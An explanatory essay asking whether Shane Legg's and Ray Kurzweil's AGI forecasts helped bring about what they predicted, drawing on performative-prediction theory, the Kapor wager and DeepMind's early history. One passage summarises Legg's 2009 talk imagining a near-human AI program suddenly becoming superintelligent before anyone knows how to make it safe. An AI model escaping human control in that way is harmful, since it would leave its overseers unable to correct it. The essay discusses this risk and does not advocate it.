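# Did the 2028 and 2029 AGI forecasts help bring about the progress they predicted?

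## What exactly did Legg and Kurzweil predict?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Researchers and writers have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed, but two forecasts are still open. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, predicted in 1999 that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has centred his forecast on 2028 since at least 2009.

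Kurzweil and Legg made different kinds of forecast, though their dates are a year apart and people tend to treat them as the same claim. Kurzweil set 2029 as a deadline and attached no probability to it, while Legg gave a range of years with 2028 somewhere near the middle. If AGI arrives in 2033, Kurzweil will have been wrong, but Legg arguably won't have been.

### Legg's spread of dates

The fullest statement comes from Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a December post in his blog's yearly review of predictions. He wrote that for ten years he had been predicting "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". This time he tried to give a full probability distribution. His most likely year was still about 2025, his expected value was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

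Legg's forecast has two central years, the mode and the mean. The mode is the most likely year, where the probability curve peaks. The mean is the average of all the possible years, each weighted by its probability. The two are the same on a symmetrical curve, but a curve for the arrival of a technology is rarely symmetrical. Seen from 2009, AGI could come at most sixteen years before 2025, but it could come a century after. Legg explained that the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 raised the mean, and that he had not become more pessimistic.

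He later named the shape as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. If that bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², then the waiting time has

- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

so the mode always comes first and the mean last. Counting from the start of 2010, a mode 15 years out and a mean 18 years out put the median (the year with even odds on either side) at about 2027.

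That discrepancy is small, but it shows that the meaning of 2028 in Legg's forecast has changed. He now gives a 50% chance by 2028, which makes that year the median. A 2023 profile in TIME traced those even odds to a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, in which he gave 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe intervened. In 2009 he had put only 10% outside the range 2018 to 2036, so by 2011 he was giving much more probability to later dates. His headline year has stayed the same for well over a decade, even though the distribution around it has shifted. Readers also reduced the forecast to a single year almost at once. The blogger Al Fin (2009) reported the 90% range in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, but under a headline that ended "2025!".

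Legg's argument began with hardware. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputers over fifty years and extended the line to about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. A desktop PC with two good graphics cards could already perform around 10^13, and he had read a paper in which weaker cards of the same type sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the remaining question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, since it would make those algorithms easier to find and they wouldn't need to be as efficient.

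Legg looked to the brain for algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that it learns from rewards much as some machine-learning programs do, and the experts he asked said they already had a pretty good idea how this worked. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and expected little help from neuroscience there for at least five years. Instead, he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build generative models powerful enough to do the cortex's job in an AGI. His date for AGI depends on this guess, which was fairly accurate in outline. Today's language models are powerful generative models, though they did not come from any of the techniques he listed.

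In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in a window of eighteen years when people with comparable knowledge, such as Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, disagreed. Legg wrote of Tenenbaum, "Let's hope that he's right." He said that the very few people he knew who followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect.

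It is unclear when Legg first settled on his date. The 2009 post implies 1999, and his December 2010 review gives 1999 outright. But in October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed the belief around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. TIME gives no year but also reports that he read the book while working as a software engineer and then made the prediction. The book came out in January 1999, so he may have read it that year and later misremembered when. Or he may have chosen the date first, and the book made him more confident in it. If the later account is right, Legg's forecast derives from Kurzweil's, and their similar dates are much weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

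He told Patel the book had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. That would raise the value of any algorithm able to use them, and better algorithms would make computing and data more valuable and attract investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a human takes in over a lifetime, and that big things would then start to happen. The argument is good, but the part about data is missing from the 2009 post, so the account he gave Patel in 2023 may be tidier than his reasoning was at the time.

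### Kurzweil's deadline

The jacket text of a later book by Kurzweil traces the 2029 prediction to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and its successor *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He based the prediction on the falling price of computation, which he had discussed well before either book. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* quotes him in 1991 on a "gradual price/performance revolution" that would make all sorts of digital technology affordable. By 1999 he had generalised this into a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each computing technology eventually reaches its limits, but engineers find a replacement and the exponential improvement continues. He also argued that the rate of improvement was itself rising exponentially. Legg wrote in 2009 that he had always been a bit sceptical of this last claim, though he was coming round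 to it.

To get from a price curve to a date, Kurzweil needed a figure for the brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 operations per second per connection:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 operations per second

A March 1999 review of the book, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, relayed his expectation that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in the early 2020s. (The review puts the brain at 20 billion calculations per second, a million times too low.)

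Kurzweil said that fast hardware alone would only give "extremely fast calculators" and that the software was the harder problem. He proposed to solve it by reverse-engineering the brain. He thought that within 20 to 25 years scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and map its connections, and that we would understand its principles of operation "well within thirty years". A machine built on those principles would then educate itself by reading all human literature and millions of web pages.

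The forecast is weak on software, because a price curve can be used to predict when hardware will be cheap but not when anyone will know what to run on it. To predict that, Kurzweil used a second exponential, for brain science, with much less evidence behind it. AI developers trained today's language models largely on text without waiting for the tiny scanners, so the last step of his route came without the steps that were supposed to lead to it. He could well turn out to be right about the year, but mostly for the wrong reasons.

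### The wager with Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) presents both men's arguments. It was the first wager that the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit devoted to long-term thinking, agreed to run. The stakes are $20,000, which go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

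The rules, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), are a lot stiffer than most things that have gone by the name. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer has to clear two bars:

- at least two of the three judges must take it for a human;
- when the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three humans.

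The deadline is the end of 2029. The judges must also be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even through an external computer, a condition that may be hard to meet by then.

Kapor argued that human knowledge is mostly tacit, learned through having a body and emotions and never written down. He thought a machine that learned from books would therefore lack it, and a determined judge would discover what it was missing. He also pointed to the 1980s, when bold claims for "expert systems" led to a boom in AI start-ups, followed by a bust when the systems disappointed.

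Nobody had won the bet as of April 2026. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%, on a question by Barnett (2020) titled *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Claims that a language model has already passed some version of the test don't settle the bet, and Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people dispute those claims.

### What would count as a hit

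Kurzweil used the Turing test as a proxy for human-level intelligence. In 2002 he argued that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without that intelligence. He now talks about AGI directly. According to *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, he told a conference in San Francisco in April 2026 that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest. That certainty is hard to square with a vague definition, and the wager is the version of his forecast that can be checked.

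Legg's 2009 post doesn't define AGI beyond "roughly human level". In Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025), he described "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can at least do the cognitive things people can typically do. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He expects "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including what a Mozart or an Einstein could do, three to six years after minimal AGI.

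Legg proposed a test in two stages. First, the system attempts a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and it fails the test if it falls short on any of them. Then a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team finds none, the system counts as AGI. By this standard, AGI had not arrived by December 2025, so 2025, the most likely year in his old forecast, passed without it. That does not count heavily against the forecast, because its distribution ran to 2036.

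When asked whether he still held to 2028, Legg said yes and referred listeners to his 2009 blog, which gives the year but not the even odds or the word "minimal". Both details matter for judging whether the forecast was right. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition or a test. Their statements therefore can't settle Legg's forecast, and certainly not Kurzweil's bet.

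### Forecasts, plans and targets

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, sort predictions about AI into four types. Timelines give the time when something will happen. Scenarios describe what will follow if certain conditions hold. Plans are conditional predictions that a scheme will succeed if someone decides to carry it out. The fourth type covers general problems with an approach and claims about the field as a whole.

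Legg's and Kurzweil's forecasts are both timelines, and Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's as a model of one that can be checked without rewording. Each forecast also includes a plan. Kurzweil's is to scan the brain and copy how it works, and Legg's is to borrow design hints from neuroscience. Legg wrote that he hoped to spend most of 2010 on the cortex question.

Their scheme leaves out targets because a target isn't a prediction. It is a date that someone commits to working towards, so it can only be met or missed, and a manager may sensibly set one that she expects to miss. A forecast of AGI by 2028 can be right even if the forecaster does nothing to bring it about. Problems arise when one person uses the same year as both, because working towards the target changes the odds that the forecast is right.

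Timeline forecasts like these two have been unreliable. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, searched the literature for predictions about AI, and Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Legg's 2009 figures of 16 and 19 years fall within that range, but Kurzweil's 30 years does not.

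Legg and Kurzweil picked their dates using methods with a bad record, but many people now think the dates look about right. Both men also worked on AI themselves. Legg went back to university in 2003 because he took his own prediction seriously, and he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Kurzweil went to work on AI at Google. Their work raises the question of whether they only foresaw AI's progress or also helped bring it about.

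## When can a forecast make itself come true?

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) illustrates it with an imagined run on a sound bank, the Last National, in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue frightens more depositors. Within two days, the withdrawals have made the bank insolvent.

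Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true". Predictions about people can change what people do, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which don't change its orbit. He also warned that such a prophecy is hard to recognise afterwards, because whoever spread a rumour that ruined a bank can point to the ruin as proof that they were right all along. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the prediction fail. For example, a traffic app's forecast that a road will be quiet can lead drivers to switch to it and fill it up.

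Merton's definition doesn't quite fit a forecast of AGI. Nobody could have shown in 1999 or 2009 that Kurzweil's date or Legg's was false, so nobody can say that it began false and became true. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by allowing the belief to be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The philosopher Matthew Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, restates the idea in terms of probability. We can then call a forecast self-fulfilling if publishing or adopting it raises the chance that it comes true, and self-defeating if doing so lowers that chance. Under this definition, a forecast based on good evidence can still be self-fulfilling. Legg, for example, may have been right about computing power and also have persuaded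 people to build what he predicted.

For a prophecy to count as self-fulfilling, Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief only reflected the facts, when it helped create them. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this, so he counts driving on the left as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. A founder who predicts AGI and then sets out to build it isn't confused about cause and effect, but an onlooker who later treats the result as proof of the founder's foresight might be.

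### Can a public forecast stay correct?

Economists had worried about this well before Merton. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in a paper the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied elections, where a published forecast may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog.

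Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because forecasters keep them to themselves. They asked when a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it. They and Simon concluded that a correct public prediction always exists if the outcome is bounded and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

The proof is short. Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces, and let q(p) be the real probability of the event once people have reacted. The rule q(p) is the response function. A forecast is self-consistent if q(p) = p, so that the announced probability is also the real one. Now consider the gap between them, q(p) − p:

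- at p = 0 the gap can't be negative, because no probability is below 0;
- at p = 1 the gap can't be positive, because no probability is above 1.

If q(p) has no jumps, the gap must be zero somewhere in between, and a forecaster who announces that value will be correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by drawing a line across a square from the left edge to the right edge. The line has to cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square.

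### What the slope means

Suppose the event is the arrival of AGI by some particular year. Here are two possible response functions, with invented numbers:

- q = 0.3 + 0.3p, which gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43;
- q = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives a self-consistent forecast of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

The self-consistent forecasts are fairly close, but the two functions treat a bad forecaster very differently.

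| Announced probability | Real probability if q = 0.3 + 0.3p | Real probability if q = 0.1 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 57% | 82% |

The slope, the number that multiplies p, is how many percentage points the real probability changes when the announced probability rises by one point. It is zero for a forecast of Halley's comet, because the forecast doesn't affect the comet's return, and negative for a self-defeating forecast.

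With a slope of 0.3, a forecaster who announces 90% is 33 points too high. With a slope of 0.8, the same forecaster is only 8 points too high, and it would take about ninety such forecasts to distinguish that error clearly from chance. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so forecasts of its arrival can't provide that many outcomes to check.

More generally, if q = a + bp, with b between 0 and 1, the self-consistent forecast is a/(1 − b). Since q has to stay between 0 and 1, a can't exceed 1 − b, so no forecast can miss by more than 1 − b. At a slope of 0.95, a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 95% would each be within five points of the truth if people believed it. At a slope of exactly 1, a has to be zero and every forecast is self-consistent, so a forecaster's accuracy would be no evidence that they knew anything about AI.

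A steep slope also magnifies the effect of other changes. If a technical advance adds two points to a, the self-consistent forecast rises by about three points when the slope is 0.3 but by ten when it is 0.8, because people react to the advance, then to the more optimistic forecasts, and so on. Most of the rise in the steep case comes from belief, but there would have been no rise without the advance, so it is a bit artificial to ask whether progress or hype was responsible.

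An early forecast's influence also lasts longer when the slope is steep. Suppose forecasters announce 90%, see what the real odds have become, announce those odds, and repeat. With a slope of 0.3, their forecasts fall to 57%, 47% and 44%, almost reaching the self-consistent value after three rounds. With a slope of 0.8, the forecasts fall to 82%, 76% and 70%, and are still at 63% after five rounds. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a similar theorem about machine-learning models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced. Retraining settles on a single stable model if, among other conditions, the model influences the data weakly enough.

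The difference a forecast made is q(p) minus the probability that would have resulted if the forecaster had stayed silent and people had kept their earlier beliefs. It is not q(p) − q(0), because announcing a probability of zero is itself a bold forecast, and people might well react to it. Suppose people already believed the probability was 40%. In the steep case, the real probability would have been 42% without the forecast, and announcing 50% would have raised it to 50%. The forecast would have contributed eight points, even though the function's slope is 0.8.

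Some recent authors use stricter terms. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) counts any forecast as self-defeating if it differs from the probability that it produces. By that definition, the 90% forecast in the steep case is self-defeating because it produces a probability of 82%, even though it raised the odds a lot. The definition is useful for scoring a forecast's accuracy, but whether Legg and Kurzweil helped to bring AGI closer depends more on whether their forecasts raised or lowered the odds.

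### When there are several right answers, or none

A response function can be curved. In Merton's bank, the risk of failure stays low while few depositors are worried, rises sharply once enough of them are, and levels off near certainty. A curve of that shape can cross the diagonal three times, and beliefs tend to settle at the two outer crossings. Either forecast, that the bank will survive or that it will fail, can then be correct if everybody believes it.

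When more than one forecast would come true if made, which one prevails may be an accident. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses an AI model that keeps adjusting its prediction to match the probability that its last prediction produced. The model ends up with an honest prediction, but which one depends on factors such as where it started.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, links the response to a forecast to the kind of people responding. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private one was available, because the announcement determines what people do. When many people are hermits, their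 reactions work against the forecast, and the forecaster has to be right about the underlying situation. AI companies could plausibly be either. A company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to do so is a tracker, while one that leaves AGI to others because the field looks crowded is a hermit.

One objection to the 1954 result, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) attributes to Henshel, is that the theorem hardly ever applies because people don't react smoothly. The objection has merit, because an abrupt reaction can make every possible forecast wrong. Suppose governments would restrict AI development as soon as the forecast reached 50%, and that this would cut the real probability from 60% to 40%. Any forecast below 50% would then be too low, and any forecast of 50% or more would be too high.

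But Henshel's objection only works for downward jumps. Suppose a forecast of 50% or more made investors rush in, raising the real probability from 20% to 70%. Forecasts of 20% and 70% would then both be self-consistent. If the real probability never falls as the forecast rises, there is always at least one self-consistent forecast, even if the probability jumps. The objection is therefore a serious problem for self-defeating forecasts but not for self-fulfilling ones.

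Economists have also disagreed about how often correct forecasts exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct alternative in principle.

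A correct forecast may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the announcement, and each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can get around this by learning from repeated trials to make well-calibrated predictions, whatever the response function and however much it jumps. That would be useful for predicting heart disease in thousands of patients, but nobody can run repeated trials on the arrival of AGI.

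Perdomo also found that such predictions can be bad. A predictor can match outcomes on average in every group, and so pass every test of calibration, while explaining none of the variation between cases. A forecaster might have done better by steering events towards a more predictable outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to predict well, which they call learning and steering. Someone who forecasts AGI and then works on it may be doing both, and we couldn't tell from a good record how much each contributed.

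### Four links

The response function is easy to write down but for a single historical event there is no way to measure it, since nobody can rerun the 2010s with a different forecast. The slope can, however, be broken into steps that leave evidence. Biggs sets out the basic sequence: someone believes that a thing is so, acts on the belief, and by acting makes it so. He then asks whether a different belief would have changed the outcome. For a forecast about technology this gives four links:

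1. People with money, skill or authority believe the forecast.
2. They act differently because of it.
3. What they do brings the predicted outcome closer.
4. Nobody else would have done the same thing in their place.

The slope is roughly the product of the strengths of the four links, so it is zero if any link fails completely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that announcing a probability ten points higher raises investors' own estimates by five points. Each of those five points brings in another $20 million, and the resulting $100 million adds two points to the chance of AGI by the forecast date. If other investors would have supplied three-quarters of the money anyway, the net gain is half a point and the slope is 0.05.

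The product also explains why one person's forecast can have a slope close to zero while everyone's shared expectation has a steep one. Most forecasters have few listeners, and those listeners hear other forecasts too. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* describes a version of this for prediction markets, where traders bet on an event that the market's own forecast can influence. If each trader has little influence on the market's forecast, the market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast, even though the collective forecast can still affect the event a great deal.

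On the first link, Biggs lists reasons why people adopt beliefs without good evidence. They may defer to an expert. One mistake may be much worse than the other, as for a depositor who loses little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but everything by leaving it in an unsound one. Or somebody else may gain from persuading them. The persuader doesn't have to be dishonest. Biggs imagines several homeopaths selling remedies that don't work. The most enthusiastic inspire the strongest placebo response, so they get the best results and prosper, while more cautious colleagues go out of business. Similarly, if investors prefer AI founders who sincerely expect AGI soon, those founders could end up with the money whether or not they have good reason to expect it.

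The second link is probably the one people most often take for granted. Merton argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them intellectually inferior, and that the resulting lack of education seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of a rationalisation for hatred and fear. If so, changing the belief alone would not have given Black Americans a decent education. A forecast can also be a rationalisation, though usually a more innocent one. A researcher who has always wanted to build a thinking machine may cite a forecast date for AGI when asking for money they would have sought anyway.

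Some theories, however, seem to motivate people. Biggs notes that Marxism and neoclassical economics each combine a claim about how the world works with a claim about how it ought to be. The belief that revolution is inevitable has inspired many Marxists to try to start one, even though an inevitable revolution logically doesn't need their help. An AGI forecast has the same effect if its audience hears that AGI is coming, that it will be wonderful or terrible, and that they should therefore help to build it.

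The fourth link extends Biggs's counterfactual from the person who held the belief to everyone who might have taken that person's place. This matters more for technology than for teaching, because a pupil usually has one mathematics teacher at a time, while a promising technology has many potential backers. If a rival would have made the same investment two years later, the forecast only brought the invention forward by two years.

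### How the links hold up in real cases

Historical evidence gives little support to Merton's own example, a bank run set in the Chicago banking panic of 1932. According to Biggs's review of later work by economic historians, the banks that failed in that panic already differed in fundamental ways from those that survived. Solvent banks could get through a panic, even after suspending withdrawals, because they kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about their finances. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened looked no different from banks that had no trouble, which suggests that runs hit sound banks too. But Biggs finds scant evidence that runs often destroyed sound banks. Depositors believed the rumours and acted on them, so the chain mostly failed at the third link, where their actions had to make the rumours come true.

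The evidence for teachers' expectations is much better, because it comes from experiments. Researchers pick a few pupils at random, convince the teacher that these pupils have unusual potential, and compare them with the rest of the class at the end of the year. Because the selection is random, the other pupils show what would have happened otherwise. When researchers plant the expectation at the start of the school year, the chosen pupils do about a third of a standard deviation better on IQ tests, which means 63% of them score above the median of the others. For trainees in the Israeli army, the effect was over twice as large.

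Outside experiments, though, teachers' expectations are usually accurate and mostly match pupils' past performance. The effects also seem to fade over the following years. An experiment can show that a mistaken belief can fulfil itself, but not that such beliefs are common. Similarly, showing that an AGI forecast could have influenced funding would not show that it did.

Biggs's example of a pure bubble is Charles Ponzi's scheme in Boston. Ponzi promised investors a profit of 50% in 45 days from trading postal coupons between countries, but he never attempted the trade. By January 1920 his agent had persuaded seventeen people to invest about $100 each. Ponzi paid them with money from later investors, they told their friends, and the sum invested quadrupled every month. About 20,000 people invested in July. For a while the returns were real, so the belief in them was correct. All four links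 held, including the last, since nobody would have invested in a scheme with no product unless they believed in the returns. The scheme collapsed after a newspaper discovered that Ponzi had an earlier arrest for fraud.

A music experiment is an intermediate case between the bank and the bubble. Salganik and Watts let people download songs from a website that showed each song's popularity, and partway through they secretly reversed the ranking. Users began to download the songs that earlier users had liked least and to neglect the favourites. Over time, however, the very best songs climbed back up the list.

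These cases differ in how much of the outcome consists of other people's behaviour. Ponzi paid returns from new investors' money, so belief could produce those returns for as long as new believers kept arriving. A song's popularity depends partly on the crowd and partly on the song. A bank's survival depends on its assets, which a rumour doesn't change, although a panic can force the bank to sell them in a hurry. In the response function, outside facts limit how far belief can move q.

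AGI is more like the bank than the bubble in one way, because a machine either can do the tasks that people can do or it can't, and investors' confidence doesn't make those tasks any easier. An AI company's share price is much more like Ponzi's returns, so a high price is poor evidence that AGI is near. But AGI differs from the bank in that belief can lead people to fund computers and researchers, which may change the underlying fact. A forecast of AGI could therefore have a steep slope, but only if progress is limited by money and talent. If it is limited by a missing idea that nobody knows how to look for, the forecast could attract a lot of investment and still be wrong.

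A forecast with a deadline fulfils itself only if the technology was already close enough, and the forecast speeds up progress enough, for it to arrive by that date. Investment that brought AGI forward from 2060 to 2040 would pass all four links and be an enormous effect, but it would not make a 2029 forecast come true. With a spread of dates like Legg's, a smaller effect can still move the arrival from the tail of the distribution to somewhere near the middle.

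## Did Legg's date shape the founding and first funding of DeepMind?

Legg was the first person to act on his forecast. According to TIME, he took it seriously enough to begin a PhD in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize.

The forecast is unlikely to have been Legg's only reason for doing a PhD. In 2002 he had come up with the phrase "artificial general intelligence", independently of the physicist Mark Gubrud, who had used it in 1997, so he might well have gone on to study the field whatever date he had in mind. But he would have had less reason to commit to a PhD just then if he had expected human-level AI in 2100. The evidence for the first two links of the four-link test, belief and action, is therefore fairly good in Legg's case, though it comes mostly from his own later account.

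By 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London. That year he gave a talk at its Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience research centre, on the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technological change becomes extremely fast. On Halloween he gave another talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, and one of the hosts described it two days later: Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, concentrated on the last of Legg's 43 slides. On it Legg made three assumptions about the early 2020s:

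- desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations per second;
- researchers would have powerful algorithms that could explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of neural network;
- neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Many research groups would then be working on brain-like designs for AGI. Some would get promising results, and the owners of the biggest supercomputers, a thousand times faster than the desktops, would let those groups use them. An almost human-level program running on such a machine might suddenly become superintelligent, at a time when nobody had a practical theory of how to make it safe.

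DeepMind's early history closely resembles the middle of that slide. A small group got promising results by training programs to play video games, and then Google bought it and supplied the computing power. Legg also told his audience about MC-AIXI, a learning algorithm that could already play noughts and crosses and simple computer games such as Pac-Man. But he was describing a danger, not a business plan, and he expected many groups to take this route. If he was right about that, DeepMind's absence would have mattered less, which weakens the case that his forecast brought about what it predicted.

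In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that December, Legg mentioned his research plans for 2010 but no company. He had already met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had become a neuroscientist and was also at University College London. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis.

### The 20-year project

Hassabis has said more than once that the founders had a timescale in mind. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 interview with Patel, he recalled that they "thought of it as a 20-year project" and said he thought they were on track. He went into more detail with the investor Harry Stebbings in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast 20VC. In Versolexis's unofficial transcript, he says that Legg used to write blog posts predicting when AGI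 would happen. He says the founders "used to do this extrapolation of compute and algorithmic progress" and predicted that AGI would take around 20 years. He adds that the posts are still online for people to check.

The posts partly support him. Legg had published a forecast with about the right timeline shortly before the company was founded, and he repeated it at the end of 2010, so the founders did not invent it after ChatGPT. But the posts contain only one founder's estimate, and his central dates were 15 and 18 years away rather than 20.

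| When | What Legg or Hassabis said | Year it points to |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg's most likely year for AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Legg's average year | 2028 |
| 2010, as Hassabis remembers it | A project of about 20 years | 2030 |
| 2024 | Hassabis wouldn't be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | by 2034 |
| April 2026 | Hassabis sees a very good chance of AGI within five years | by 2031 |

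A few years' difference is trivial for a forecast this uncertain, but it matters to the claim that the project is on track. Hassabis's 2024 estimate of "within a decade" would have allowed it to finish four years late. The standard has also shifted. Legg's 2009 forecast was only for "roughly human level" AGI, while Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind and says DeepMind always has. By this stricter definition, Hassabis's current dates point to the early 2030s.

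The word "extrapolation" also slightly overstates what Legg did. He had a curve for computing power, but for algorithms he relied on experts' impressions and his own guess. Patel asked Hassabis whether he had foreseen in 2010 that AI would mean spending billions of dollars. Hassabis said "We thought that actually" and then credited Legg, who "always thought in terms of compute curves" and compared them roughly with the brain. But in the 2009 post, Legg had concluded that computing power was unlikely to be the issue any more.

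No public document from 2010 seems to contain a 20-year figure. In a line from their business plan, quoted by Barrington in *The Infinity Machine by Sebastian Mallaby (2026)*, the founders argued that society's problems, from the financial crisis to feeding a growing population, were outrunning the human brain's ability to solve them, and that AGI was "the solution to this problem". That line gives no date. In a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis described the pitch as solving intelligence first, then using it to solve everything else. That pitch has no date either. Legg summarised the company's history for a student workshop in *From academia to industry* (2014). He described the founders' vision as combining machine learning with neuroscience to create "artificial agents with general intelligence", and gave no year.

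The story may have become neater in memory. Hassabis told Patel that nobody was thinking about AI in 2010, but that he and Legg were "already thinking 20 years ago" about its consequences. Twenty years before that interview was 2004, five years before they met. He may have meant that they were thinking twenty years ahead, or he may just say "20 years" when he means a long time. Just after calling DeepMind a 20-year project, he made the joke that ambitious technologies are always 20 years away.

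The founders probably talked about a span of roughly twenty years, since Legg had been publishing almost exactly that forecast. It is much less clear that they built a plan around it, with deadlines for specific results. Believing that AGI was a couple of decades away could have encouraged them to start a company without determining what they did in any particular year.

### Peter Thiel's two million dollars

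The fullest history of DeepMind's early funding is in *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis and an account of the company. Sebastian Mallaby is a journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, which says he spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis. The book is therefore a very good source on how Hassabis now sees these events, but a weaker one on what he believed in 2010, because it depends on memories more than a decade old and its main witness has an obvious interest in how the story is told. Mallaby also interviewed colleagues, critics and rivals, which makes the book less dependent on Hassabis's account.

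He told the story of the first investment at the book's launch, which CFR hosted. In 2010, Hassabis went to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who took superhuman AI seriously when few others did. There he met Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had been a chess champion. Hassabis didn't mention his company at first and instead talked to Thiel about chess, particularly the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel found him interesting and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company. Thiel invested $2 million for half of it.

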